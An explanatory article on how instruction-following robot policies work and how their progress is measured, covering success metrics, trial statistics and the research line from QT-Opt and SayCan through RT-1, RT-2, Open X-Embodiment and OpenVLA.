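# The pace of progress in instruction-following robots

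## What instruction-following robots do and how they are scored

Instruction-following robots take a command in ordinary language, such as "put the cup in the sink", and carry it out using learned control rather than a program written for that task. Many consist of one or two arms with two-fingered grippers, mounted on a table or a wheeled base; some are humanoids. Most robots now used in industry follow fixed routines instead. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. That arm would miss the joint if the frame were moved half a metre.

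### From command to movement

An instruction-following robot runs a policy, a learned program that turns camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction into movements. For example, the policy might receive pictures from cameras above a table and on the robot's wrists, joint positions from sensors, and the text "put the cup in the sink". It then outputs a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, which specifies where the gripper should be and how far open at moments a fraction of a second apart. The robot executes part of the chunk, takes new pictures and runs the policy again, until the cup is in the sink or somebody stops the trial.

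Systems differ in how many steps they predict and how many they execute. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, uses a policy that predicts 16 steps at ten steps a second. The robot executes eight of them, so it moves for 0.8 seconds between observations. Each step consists of twenty numbers, ten per arm: three for the gripper's position, six for its orientation and one for its opening. π0.7, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, outputs 50 steps, of which the robot executes 15 or 25 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*). A robot that takes 50 steps a second therefore gets a new chunk of steps two or three times a second. The robot discards the rest of each chunk so that it can respond to changes, such as a cup starting to slip, before the planned steps run out.

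The robot has to learn what a sink looks like and how to close a gripper on a handle through training rather than explicit programming. The usual method is imitation learning, in which the policy learns to reproduce the actions recorded in demonstrations. Most demonstrations come from teleoperation, where a person controls the robot remotely while a computer logs the images and motions. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says that somebody drives the robot through the task hundreds of times and a model learns from the recordings.

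Robots that learn by imitation also copy faults in the demonstrations. Some of the Toyota recordings began with the robot standing still, because the operator was slow to start or the control software was still loading. The TRI LBM Team found that policies trained on those recordings had trouble starting to move in simulation.

A few hundred demonstrations teach a robot one task in conditions similar to those in the recordings. To go beyond this, researchers pretrain a policy on broad data, then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for a particular task or robot. A policy pretrained on many tasks, places or robot bodies is a robot foundation model, even if no one fine-tunes it.

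A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a model pretrained on images and text and then trained to output robot actions. Its builders hope that what it learned about cups and sinks from captioned photographs will help it control a robot arm. Rivière and Denain list other robot foundation models that were developed from video generators, large-scale simulation or large collections of robot recordings.

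### Actions as tokens and actions by flow matching

A language model produces text as a string of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, while a robot's movements are continuous quantities. A VLA has to connect the two, and there are two common ways to do this.

One method is to turn movements into tokens. The builder divides the range of each number that describes a movement into bins, and the model predicts the index of the right bin as it would predict the next word. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes two variants. RT-2, an early VLA from Google DeepMind, writes the indices as text, in a string of integers. The open model OpenVLA reuses the least-used tokens of its language model to represent the bins. With this method, builders can keep the language model's design and use the same training objective for web data and robot data.

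Turning actions into binned tokens limits precision to the width of a bin and takes time. A 16-step chunk in Toyota's format holds 320 numbers, and generating 320 tokens one after another is slow for a robot that must act several times a second. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues used FAST, which compresses the chunk before it becomes tokens, and brought the average down to about 42 tokens on Toyota's data.

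Flow matching keeps the numbers continuous and generates the whole chunk together. In training, the computer takes a recorded chunk *A* and an equally long list of random numbers *ε*, and blends them:

*A*τ = τ*A* + (1 − τ)*ε*

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recording). A network receives the blend, the value of τ, the images and the instruction, and learns to output *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. The loss is the squared distance between its output and that direction. At run time there is no recording, so the policy starts from fresh noise and repeatedly computes a direction and moves a little way along it.

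Suppose, for example, that the recorded movement is a single number, 4 centimetres, and the noise is −1. The direction is then 4 − (−1) = 5. Each move covers one fifth of this and adds 1, so five moves turn −1 into 4. π0.7 also takes five such moves to produce a chunk, though with real data the direction changes between moves.

Starting from random noise lets the network learn more than one way to make the same movement. If half the operators reach past a bottle on its left and half on its right, a network trained to output one best guess may steer down the middle, into the bottle. With flow matching, some random starts lead to the left path and others to the right. Models that output tokens can also handle this, because they assign probabilities to bins and then pick one. The Toyota policy uses diffusion, a closely related method that also removes noise step by step.

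It is still unsettled which route is better. *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that tokens cause long delays at run time but make training more efficient and preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining. π0.7 combines the two routes by training its large pretrained part on FAST tokens and using a smaller flow-matching network to generate the robot's movements. But Lin and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from adding action tokens to the training of flow-matching policies.

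### Four kinds of progress

People who say robots have improved may mean that the robots follow more commands, fail less often, work faster, or succeed with objects, places, tasks or robot bodies that were absent from their training, which is called transfer.

Suppose one robot folds the same model of cardboard box 200 times in a row, at the same bench, without a failure. Another robot, in a kitchen it has never been in, carries out 14 of 20 commands that nobody rehearsed there. The first robot has made progress in reliability. Its failure rate on that box is probably below 1.5%, by a rule worked out below, but it has followed only one command in one place, and nobody knows whether it could fold a larger box. The second robot has made progress in commands and transfer, but its 30% failure rate would be too high for any packing line. Because the two robots have made different kinds of progress,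 it makes little sense to ask which is further ahead.

Which scale matters depends on the job. Rivière and Denain note that a factory can set up a stable environment to suit the robot, whereas a home changes constantly, and owners don't want to retrain a robot after buying new pans. Roboticists they interviewed estimated that deployed warehouse picking is more than 99% reliable. For laundry and cleaning at home, they think reliability above 90% would open a large market, provided the robot could handle whatever the household contained.

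The number of commands is the easiest of the four to inflate. "Pick up the red cup" and "pick up the blue cup" count as two commands but require nearly the same skill. Lin and colleagues test new wording and new objects separately. They start with familiar objects and standard instructions, then reword the instructions for the same objects, so that a brush becomes "the handle with soft bristles". Finally, they return to the standard wording and use objects absent from the target robot's training data. Passing the rewording test shows that a policy can connect new language to objects it has already handled, but not that it can handle new ones.

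Researchers commonly report a robot's speed relative to a person's, and Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower. A robot can make up part of the difference by working 20 hours a day. Throughput, the number of successes per hour, combines speed and reliability. A robot that makes 60 attempts an hour and succeeds in 90% of them scores 54, while one that makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 60% scores 60, but someone has to clean up after its 40 failures.

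### What counts as a success

The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task under a stated rule, and it can depend heavily on that rule. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning-based papers on multi-fingered robot hands. One of them requires a grasped object to stay 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires only half a second in simulation. A third paper scores the same trials under two sets of thresholds, and the success rates differ by nearly twenty percentage points.

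Automatic scoring introduces its own errors. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a simulated test that recorded a success in five of its 200 scenes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful. A policy that did nothing would therefore have scored 2.5%.

Even with a careful scoring rule, a success rate depends on how hard the testers made the task. The TRI LBM Team aimed for tasks on which policies would succeed about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate, and they regard the relative rates as the important result. An 80% success rate from one laboratory therefore cannot be ranked against a 60% from another unless both tests used the same tasks, robot, scoring rule and amount of task-specific data.

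Partial credit, also called task completion or task progress in papers, gives points for milestones. Putting a cup in the sink might have four: reaching the cup, grasping it, carrying it to the sink, and letting go over the basin. A robot that always drops the cup on the rim would earn 75% partial credit but have a success rate of zero. A reader who mistakes one figure for the other will be badly misled. The gap is often smaller. When π0.7 folded shirts on a type of arm for which it had no laundry data, Ai and colleagues recorded 85.6% task progress and 80% success.

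Partial credit is still worth recording for statistical reasons. Snyder and colleagues found in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) that graded scores separate two policies in fewer trials than pass-or-fail scores do. In one comparison that Abuelsamen cites, graded scores needed 18 trials and pass-or-fail scores needed 80. But graded scores also require more judgement. When the TRI LBM Team had different people re-mark about 27% of its real-world trials, the two groups disagreed on 2.3% of the overall successes and 6.3% of the detailed questions.

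Out-of-the-box testing, which papers often call "zero-shot", means testing a robot without fine-tuning it on the task or place in question. The task may still have appeared in the training data. For example, π0.7 makes espresso out of the box, but its training data included espresso-making. Whether the robot has also achieved transfer depends on what was in the pretraining data, and even the developers may find that hard to establish when the dataset is very large.

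Some studies report prediction error, the gap between the action a model predicts and the recorded action, instead of testing the model on a robot. Prediction error is easy to measure because it needs only stored demonstrations. This makes it attractive for fitting scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error or score from the amount of data, model size or computing used. A smaller error is encouraging, but the robot may still fail at a task such as putting a cup in the sink.

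### How much twenty trials can show

Robot trials are slow. Someone has to put the cup back each time, so a typical test is small, and chance has a lot of room. Take the kitchen robot's 14 successes in 20, and treat the commands as repeated trials of one underlying success rate. The observed rate is 70%. A standard way to find the range of true rates compatible with it is the Wilson interval, which Abuelsamen gives as

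(2*np* + *z*² ± *z*√(4*np*(1 − *p*) + *z*²)) / (2(*n* + *z*²))

where *n* is the number of trials, *p* the observed rate, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *n* = 20 and *p* = 0.7, the part before the ± sign is 28 + 3.84 = 31.84. The part after it is 1.96 × √(16.8 + 3.84), or 8.90. The denominator is 47.68. The interval runs from 22.94/47.68 to 40.74/47.68, which is 48% to 85%. The robot might fail every other time or only one time in seven. With 140 successes in 200, the same 70% would give an interval of 63% to 76%.

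Now suppose a rival robot manages 10 out of 20, a difference of 20 points. If the two robots were equally good, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still occur by chance about one time in four. Abuelsamen calculates that estimating a single success rate to within ten points either way takes about 100 trials. Of the 113 papers in that survey, only 70 state how many trials are behind a reported rate, and where papers give a count per task or condition on a real robot, the most common is ten. The survey covers robot hands, most of them never tested on spoken or written commands, but the arithmetic is the same for any robot. The TRI LBM Team, whom Abuelsamen quotes, see a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". They ran 50 real trials for each combination of task, policy and condition, in random order, and the people running the trials did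 not know which policy was controlling the robot.

A run without failures needs a slightly different calculation. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* successful trials in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Twenty successful trials in a row are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%, and 200 with a rate of up to about 1.5%. To support a claim of 99% reliability at this level of confidence, a robot needs about 300 trials without a failure, and to support 99.9% it needs about 3,000. A flawless demonstration video usually shows a single trial, so it is very weak evidence of reliability.

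These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that nobody chose the figure after seeing the results. Both assumptions can fail, and the real uncertainty is usually wider than the printed interval. Another survey that shares the title *Physical AI* (2026) notes that trials may be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation. For example, 200 boxes from one batch on one afternoon are weaker evidence than 200 spread over a month. *SuperSuit* (2026), a study of a robot-teaching interface, gives an interval of 43.3% to 81.9% for 13 successes in 20, but says that even this is too optimistic because each figure comes from the best of three saved versions of the policy.

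### Why long tasks fail

A household chore requires a robot to complete a series of steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps fail independently, a task of *k* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ. A 20-step chore therefore succeeds about 82% of the time if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and about 36% of the time if each succeeds 95% of the time. A robot that looks nearly perfect on single commands can thus fail most of the time at clearing a kitchen. To finish a 20-step chore nine times in ten, it needs a success rate of about 99.5% on every step. Even short tasks can have many steps; the hard tasks in the study by Lin and colleagues averaged 13 steps in 93 seconds.

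A robot that fumbles a cup can still complete the step if it sees the cup on the counter and tries again. If it repairs a share *r* of its slips, its chance of getting through a step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. With *p* at 95% and *r* at 80%, that comes to 99%, and the chance of completing the 20-step task rises from 36% to 82% without any improvement in first attempts. Rivière and Denain describe a robot that puts earphones into their charging case and corrects the ones it has misaligned. Such repairs do not lower the success rate, but they add to the time taken. Some slips, such as dropping an egg, cannot be repaired.

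Independence can also fail in the other direction, when a robot undoes its own work. *HandsOn* (2026), a simulated benchmark, includes a chained task in which the robot must adjust a laptop's display and then put a mouse on its pad. The robot got past the laptop step in 146 trials. The mouse did not reach the pad in any of them, and in 111 the robot went back and pushed the display out of position. Nothing in the scene marked the laptop step as finished, so the policy had to infer from the images whether it was.

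## 2018 to 2022: from grasping to hundreds of commands

In 2018, seven robot arms at Google practised picking objects out of bins but took no commands. By December 2022, Google had a robot that could follow 744 instructions in an office kitchen, although most of them amounted to picking something up and putting it somewhere else.

Ted Xiao, a former Google DeepMind researcher who worked on these robots, divides robot learning into three eras in an interview condensed in Machine Heart's *Embodied AI Unveiled*. In the first, which began around 2015, researchers wanted to prove that a real robot could learn every step from camera image to movement. In the second, from about 2022, they began using language and vision models built for other purposes. Xiao's example of the third is Gemini Robotics, a 2025 Google DeepMind project that expanded the models, the data and the range of robot bodies together.

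### Grasping by trial and error

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained robot arms to grasp objects without human demonstrations. It used reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. An arm earned 1 if it held an object above a set height at the end of an attempt and 0 if it did not. It also lost 0.05 for each step, which encouraged quick grasps.

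Each attempt lasted up to 20 steps. At each step, a neural network called a Q-function used the camera picture to estimate the total reward that would follow from a given movement. The software drew 64 random movements, kept the six with the highest estimates, drew 64 more that resembled those six, and chose from the new batch. Training moved the estimate for each step towards the best estimate at the next step, so a successful lift gradually raised the estimates for the earlier movements that had made it possible. In one trial the robot knocked over a ketchup bottle, which made the bottle easier to grasp.

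The network learned from 580,000 grasp attempts, collected over four months and about 800 robot-hours. Random movements would almost never have lifted anything, so a crude hand-written program made the first attempts and succeeded in 15–30% of them. The learned policy took over once it succeeded in 50% of its attempts. Staff changed the objects every four hours during the working day and left the robots unattended at night.

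On objects absent from training, the policy succeeded 87% of the time. After the robots made 28,000 more grasps while training continued, the rate rose to 96% over about 700 attempts. In those tests, the robot could drop each object back into the bin. When a robot had 30 attempts to clear 28 objects without replacement, it succeeded in 76% of attempts. It emptied the bin in only two of five runs because the last objects were small and often stuck in corners.

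### Why reinforcement learning was slow to widen

Three years later, the same approach covered twelve tasks. *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) trained one policy on seven robots to lift any object, lift seven particular kinds of plastic food and similar items, and do four placing tasks with a divided plate. The policy received its task as a code number, so these robots did not follow language either. It succeeded 89% of the time at lifting any object, but its average over the twelve tasks was 58%, and its lowest success rate on any task was 29%.

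One obstacle was that every task needed its own way of recognizing success. It is easy to check automatically whether a robot has lifted an object, but harder to check whether a carrot lies in the right section of a plate. The team trained a network to judge the last picture of each attempt, using about 5,000 pictures per task that people had labelled. At that rate, 744 commands would need about 3.7 million labelled pictures.

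The robot also has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from success. Google's team used easy tasks to collect accidental successes at harder ones, since a robot told to lift anything will sometimes lift the sausage. Such attempts supplied 11,200 successful sausage lifts, compared with 800 from attempts aimed at the sausage. A policy trained only on those successes and 4,600 failures reached a 3% success rate, while the twelve-task policy, which also learned from failures at other tasks, reached 39%. But when the team used every attempt as training data for every task, the average success rate fell to 35%, even after they balanced the data.

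New tasks did become faster to add. The policy had never handled cloth, but after about 14,000 attempts, which took seven robots less than a day, it picked up a cloth 70% of the time and covered an object with it 44% of the time. Another 16,000 attempts raised those rates to 92% and 79%. This was far quicker than four months, but each new task still required thousands of attempts and another round of labelling.

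Google's team then shifted towards imitation learning. Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, dates this to around when other researchers were starting to train large imitation models and reinforcement learning from stored data was still unproven on such robots. The first large result was BC-Z, a policy that imitated demonstrations of about 100 tasks and took commands in language.

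### SayCan: choosing the next skill

A policy that can obey "pick up the sponge" may still be useless to someone who says they have spilled a drink. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presents SayCan, a system that uses a language model to turn such requests into a series of short skills, each with a text label, for a wheeled robot with one arm. The skills came mostly from imitation learning, which gave higher success rates at that stage, but the estimates of whether a skill would work came from reinforcement learning in simulation.

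To choose a skill, the software gives the language model the request and the opening of a numbered plan. The model does not write the next line freely. It assigns a probability to each label in the robot's repertoire, so it cannot propose a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. A value function, which is a network much like the one that guided grasping, then looks at the camera image and estimates the chance that each skill would succeed from the robot's current position. The reward in its training was 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward is also a probability. The software multiplies the two:

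score = *p*(label is the right next step | request, steps so far) × *p*(skill succeeds | current image)

The robot carries out the highest-scoring skill. The software then adds that skill's label to the plan and repeats the calculation until "done" scores highest.

Suppose someone asks for help with a spill while the robot is facing an apple on a counter, and the sponge is across the room. All the numbers below are invented.

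| Moment | Skill | Language score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Start | Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Start | Pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.017 |
| Sponge in view | Pick up the sponge | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.560 |
| Sponge in view | Find a sponge | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Sponge in view | Pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

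At the start, the language model alone would have the robot try to grasp a sponge that isn't there, and the value function alone would score finding a sponge only slightly higher than grabbing the apple. Multiplying the two scores favours finding the sponge. Once the robot finds it, the longer plan changes the language scores, and the new picture changes the estimated chances of success.

Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions, from single actions to requests that needed ten or more steps. Three people judged each plan and each execution, and at least two had to consider it correct. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, 84% of plans were correct and the robot completed 74% of the instructions. In a real office kitchen, 81% of plans were correct, but the robot completed 60% of the instructions, so most of the decline came from errors in movement. Without the value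 function, 67% of plans in the mock kitchen were correct.

The system had no good way to detect that a skill had failed when its value function had given a high probability of success. It was also limited by its skills. After the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, the system planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

### A better language model, with no new robot data

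The first version of the SayCan paper appeared in April 2022. Within months, the team had replaced the system's language model, FLAN, with a larger one, PaLM, a change that required no new demonstrations. On the same 101 instructions in the mock kitchen, the share of correct plans rose from 70% to 84%, and the share of instructions completed rose from 61% to 74%.

Ahn and colleagues describe this as halving the errors, which is about right for planning, where the error rate fell from 30% to 16%. Execution errors fell by only a third, from 39% to 26%. With 101 instructions, and if the two tests are treated as independent samples, a gap as large as the one in execution would arise by chance about one time in twenty, and the one in planning about one time in fifty. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and FLAN had 137 billion. The comparison does not isolate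 the effect of size, because the models also had different training data. In a separate planning test without a robot, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did nearly as well as the largest.

This is an early measured case of robots benefiting from progress outside robotics, and it took the robot team very little work. However, a better language model only helped the robot choose skills, and could not improve its physical execution of them, such as its grip on a drawer handle.

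### RT-1: one policy for 744 commands

*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) focused on the skills themselves. Over 17 months, people used virtual-reality controllers to record about 130,000 demonstrations on 13 robots, mostly in mock-ups of office kitchens. A policy, also called RT-1, then learned to imitate the demonstrations.

RT-1 takes the six most recent camera images and an instruction. An image network pretrained on labelled photographs processes each image, with the instruction fed into its inner layers so that it can pick out the relevant object early. The system compresses each image to eight tokens and passes all 48 tokens to a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The transformer outputs eleven values: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the wheeled base, and one that switches between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. Each value falls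 into one of 256 bins. RT-1 does this three times a second. It has only 35 million parameters because a larger network would have been too slow to control the robot. Its successor, RT-2, was a far larger vision-language-action model (VLA).

Of the 744 commands, 337 have the form "move this near that", and 376 are for picking objects up, putting them into containers or taking them out. Only the other 31 involve anything else, such as opening drawers or knocking cans over. MT-Opt's twelve tasks were also mostly lifting and placing, so the number of distinct movements grew much less than the number of commands.

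RT-1 succeeded 97% of the time on commands from its training data, in more than 200 trials with the objects in varied positions. Its success rate was 76% on new commands, 83% with distracting objects on the counter, and 59% against new backgrounds, including new kitchens. The new commands recombined familiar verbs and objects. For example, the training data might have included moving an apple near other things and moving other things near a sponge, but not moving the apple near the sponge. Brohan and colleagues say that RT-1 could not produce a completely new motion.

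The paper's main text gives 21 new commands, while an appendix lists 53. The 76% success rate fits 16 successes in 21, with a Wilson interval of 55% to 89%. The interval for the 22 background trials is 39% to 77%. RT-1 clearly did worse in unfamiliar surroundings than on familiar commands, but the tests were too small to measure the difference precisely.

The team also trained two earlier designs on the same demonstrations and retrained RT-1 on reduced datasets. The results, in per cent, were as follows.

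| Design and training data | Seen commands | New commands | Distractors | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, all data | 97 | 76 | 83 | 59 |
| BC-Z, all data | 72 | 19 | 47 | 41 |
| Gato, all data | 65 | 52 | 43 | 35 |
| RT-1, 51% of demonstrations, all commands | 71 | 52 | 39 | 59 |
| RT-1, 37% of demonstrations, all commands | 55 | 57 | 35 | 47 |
| RT-1, 22% of demonstrations, all commands | 59 | 14 | 31 | 41 |
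| RT-1, 97% of demonstrations, 75% of commands | 86 | 67 | 42 | 53 |

Brohan and colleagues reduced the amount of data by capping the number of demonstrations per command. They reduced its variety by dropping the quarter of commands with the fewest demonstrations, which removed only 3% of the recordings. RT-1's average success rate across the three tests of transfer fell from 73% to 54% with the narrower dataset and to 50% with half the data. They conclude that variety matters more than quantity.

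That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it only moderately. Much of the effect comes from the distractor test, which had 30 trials. Results with the smaller datasets are also erratic, since cutting the data from 51% to 37% appears to improve performance on new commands, which is probably noise. For familiar commands, quantity mattered more than variety. Halving the data lowered performance by 26 points, while reducing its variety lowered it by 11. "Variety" here also means more commands in similar kitchens, so the experiment did not test what recordings from many different buildings would have added.

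RT-1 could also learn from data collected by the bin-picking arms of 2018. The team added 209,000 of those arms' successful grasps to the training data and tested the kitchen robot on a similar bin. Its success rate rose from 22% to 39% over 72 grasps, and fell by only two points on its usual tasks. A policy trained only on the old arms' data scored zero, so that data helped only when combined with data from the robot being tested.

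Better policies also helped robots carry out long requests, even when the language model that planned the steps stayed the same. Under SayCan, RT-1 completed 67% of 15 long instructions in one kitchen, against 53% for BC-Z, a difference of two instructions. In a second kitchen, less like the training rooms, RT-1 again completed 67%, while BC-Z fell to 13%.

### The plateau before RT-1

Shortly before this progress, both reinforcement learning and imitation learning had reached diminishing returns and the team had stalled, according to Xiao's account as retold by Machine Heart. The team used the time to record about 87,000 demonstrations in a miniature kitchen, and a colleague, Yao Lu, rewrote the training software. The success rate of imitation learning, which had seemed stuck at about 80%, rose to 90–95%.

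This would mean that failures fell by at least half. In Xiao's account, much of the improvement came from the rewrite, but the new data arrived in the same period, and the account does not separate their effects. It also omits the tasks and the number of trials behind the percentages. The article is a condensed retelling, and its figures for RT-1 (87,000 demonstrations and about 500 tasks) are lower than those in the paper.

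The experiments on RT-1 make it more plausible that the rewrite explains the jump, because they changed the design while holding the data fixed. Replacing the 256 bins with a single bell-shaped distribution for each movement, which can represent only one way of doing something, lowered success on familiar commands from 97% to 68%. Removing the past images lowered it to 82%. Each change reduced success by at least as much as the rewrite is supposed to have raised it. Halving the data had a similar effect, so either the rewrite or the data could explain the jump, and probably both contributed.

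If a good part of the progress was engineering, then a plateau in success rates is weak evidence that a method has reached its limit, because the fault may be in the training system. A jump after a repair is equally weak evidence of future gains, since a team can make a particular repair only once. Progress also depends on how many people are looking for such faults. In the Stanford talk *Robotics and Imitation Learning*, Xiao said that some of these projects had more than 40 people working on them for many years. A smaller team could collect the same demonstrations and still get a much worse robot.

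## 2023 to 2024: web knowledge and pooled robot data

RT-1 learned to follow commands from recordings that one company made in one kind of kitchen. Between July 2023 and October 2024, four projects gave robot policies more to learn from. RT-2 started from a model already trained on web images and text. Open X-Embodiment pooled recordings from dozens of laboratories, and OpenVLA combined both approaches in a model that anyone could download. π0 added about 10,000 hours of recordings, many showing harder tasks such as folding laundry.

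### RT-2: movements written as text

In SayCan, a language model chose a skill and a separate network carried it out. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) used one model for both. The Google DeepMind team started with two vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text. These were PaLI-X, in versions with 5 and 55 billion parameters, and PaLM-E, with 12 billion.

To let such a model control an arm, the team wrote each step of movement as a string of eight whole numbers. One signals whether the task is finished, three give the change in the gripper's position, three give the change in its rotation, and one gives how far it is open. The other seven are each the index of one of 256 bins. If the gripper can move up to 5 centimetres either way in a step, each position bin covers about 0.4 millimetres, and an index near 128 means almost no movement. The team turned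 every robot recording into a question about a picture, asking what the robot should do to carry out an instruction, with the string as the answer.

They then trained the model on these questions and on web material together, so that it would retain what it had learned from the web. The web material was mostly captioned pictures and questions about pictures. Robot recordings made up about half the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. The recordings came from RT-1's kitchens, and the team compared RT-2 with an RT-1 trained on the same ones. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

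| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55 billion) | RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar commands | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| New objects, easier | 31 | 70 | 84 |
| New objects, harder | 43 | 62 | 76 |
| New backgrounds, easier | 71 | 96 | 75 |
| New backgrounds, harder | 9 | 48 | 71 |
| New places, easier | 26 | 63 | 36 |
| New places, harder | 14 | 35 | 33 |
| Average of the six new conditions | 32 | 62 | 62 |

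The policies performed about equally well on familiar commands. In the new conditions, success nearly doubled seven months after RT-1 with the same robot and demonstrations, making this one of the better like-for-like comparisons of the period. The results in individual rows are less reliable. RT-1 scored higher on the "harder" objects than on the "easier" ones, perhaps because the harder tasks only involved picking things up, while six of the ten easier commands involved moving one object next to another.

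RT-1's 32% is also far below the 73% it averaged on the transfer tests in its own paper. The new tests were harder and included picking up a wristwatch against an unfamiliar background, so comparing RT-2's 62% with that 73% would wrongly suggest that robots had got worse.

The doubling is a poor guide to later progress, because RT-2 was about 140 to 1,600 times the size of RT-1, depending on the version. The team could make that jump in seven months because others had already built the large models, and nobody could repeat it every seven months. The largest version was too big for a computer on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and chose one to three actions a second.

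RT-2 could also use knowledge that was not in the robot recordings. The team asked it to move a can to a picture of a named celebrity, move a banana near the sum of two plus one, or find a healthy snack, and gave some commands in Spanish, German or French. RT-1 succeeded in 17% of these tests, the 12-billion-parameter version of RT-2 in 40% and the 55-billion-parameter version in 60%. All of the commands required movements that the robot had already learned, such as picking up an object or moving it near another.

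Brohan and colleagues state that the web data did not enable the robot to perform new motions, which they attribute to a lack of variety in the skills demonstrated. RT-2 did poorly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding a towel. In a separate set-up for pushing objects around a table, RT-2 correctly moved to a pen and pushed it, but the pen rolled off the edge.

Later models were smaller. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), which describes an open robot and its software, reports that most vision-language models used in this way now have 2 to 4 billion parameters. Joint training also mattered less when the robot data was varied. It had raised the 55-billion-parameter model's average in new conditions from 52% to 63%, but three months later a team training a 5-billion-parameter model on data from many robots found no consistent benefit from it.

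### Open X-Embodiment: pooling the laboratories' data

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) brought together 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories. The collection held more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. Most showed a robot picking something up and putting it down, although some included wiping or assembling.

The policies the team tested learned from only nine of the 22 robot types, because the collection was still growing. For each dataset, the team kept one camera view and converted every action to seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening. The team did not standardize what these numbers meant across robots. The same value could be a position on one arm and a speed on another, so the policy had to infer from the image which kind of robot it was controlling.

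Researchers trained RT-1's design on the pooled data and called the result RT-1-X. In the laboratories with small datasets, they compared it with the policy each laboratory had developed for its own robot. RT-1-X did better on four of five datasets, and its average success rate was about 50% higher in relative terms, as a rise from 40% to 60% would be. The gain must have come from the other robots' data, because RT-1-X was no larger than RT-1, and RT-1 trained on each dataset alone did no better on average than the laboratories' own policies.

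Pooling did not help where a laboratory already had plenty of data. The team tested this with Google's kitchen recordings and with Bridge, a large dataset from the WidowX robot arm. RT-2-X is the 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2, trained on web material and the pooled robot data. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Test | RT-1, that robot's data only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
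|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge tasks, at Stanford | 40 | 27 | 50 |
| Bridge tasks, at Berkeley | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Google kitchen skills | 92 | 73 | 91 |

O'Neill and colleagues attribute the losses to model size, arguing that a network with 35 million parameters was too small to learn from data on so many different robots, while 55 billion parameters were enough. They conclude that pooling can improve performance even where data is plentiful, if the model is large enough.

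The table supports the first half of that explanation better than the conclusion. RT-2-X differs from RT-1 in size and web pretraining as well as robot data, and the team did not train a 55-billion-parameter model on Bridge alone. RT-2-X's advantage at Stanford might therefore have nothing to do with pooling. The effect of pooling is easier to see on Google's robot, because RT-2's only robot data was Google's own recordings. RT-2 and RT-2-X both scored 91% on familiar commands, and they scored 62% and 61% respectively in tests with new objects, backgrounds and places. Pooling did give Google's robot skills from another arm, as discussed below.

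The study did not test whether a policy trained on pooled data could control a type of robot absent from that data. The dataset has stayed in use longer than the policies. *OpenEAI-Platform* presents a model that, in 2026, still used Open X-Embodiment as its only source of robot data for pretraining.

### OpenVLA: a model outsiders could test

Researchers outside Google could not retrain RT-2-X or inspect how it worked. A review of such models, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), says reproducibility was a major barrier until OpenVLA appeared in June 2024. *OpenVLA* (2024), by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and other institutions, came with the trained model, its training code and instructions for adapting it.

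OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters. It builds on an open vision-language model called Prismatic and was trained on 970,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, using action bins much like RT-2's. Training took 64 data-centre processors 14 days. Adapting the model took much less computation. By updating 1.4% of the parameters, a laboratory could fit it to a new task in 10 to 15 hours on one processor. In 33 trials of each method, this partial update succeeded 68% of the time and full retraining 70%.

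The team tested OpenVLA and RT-2-X on the same tasks from the same starting positions, giving half marks for partial success on some tasks. On the WidowX arm, OpenVLA scored 70.6% and RT-2-X 50.6% over 170 trials each. On Google's robot, the scores were 85.0% and 78.3%, a difference of four trials in 60 that could easily be due to chance. RT-1-X and Octo, a small open policy not built on a vision-language model, scored between 18% and 34% on both robots.

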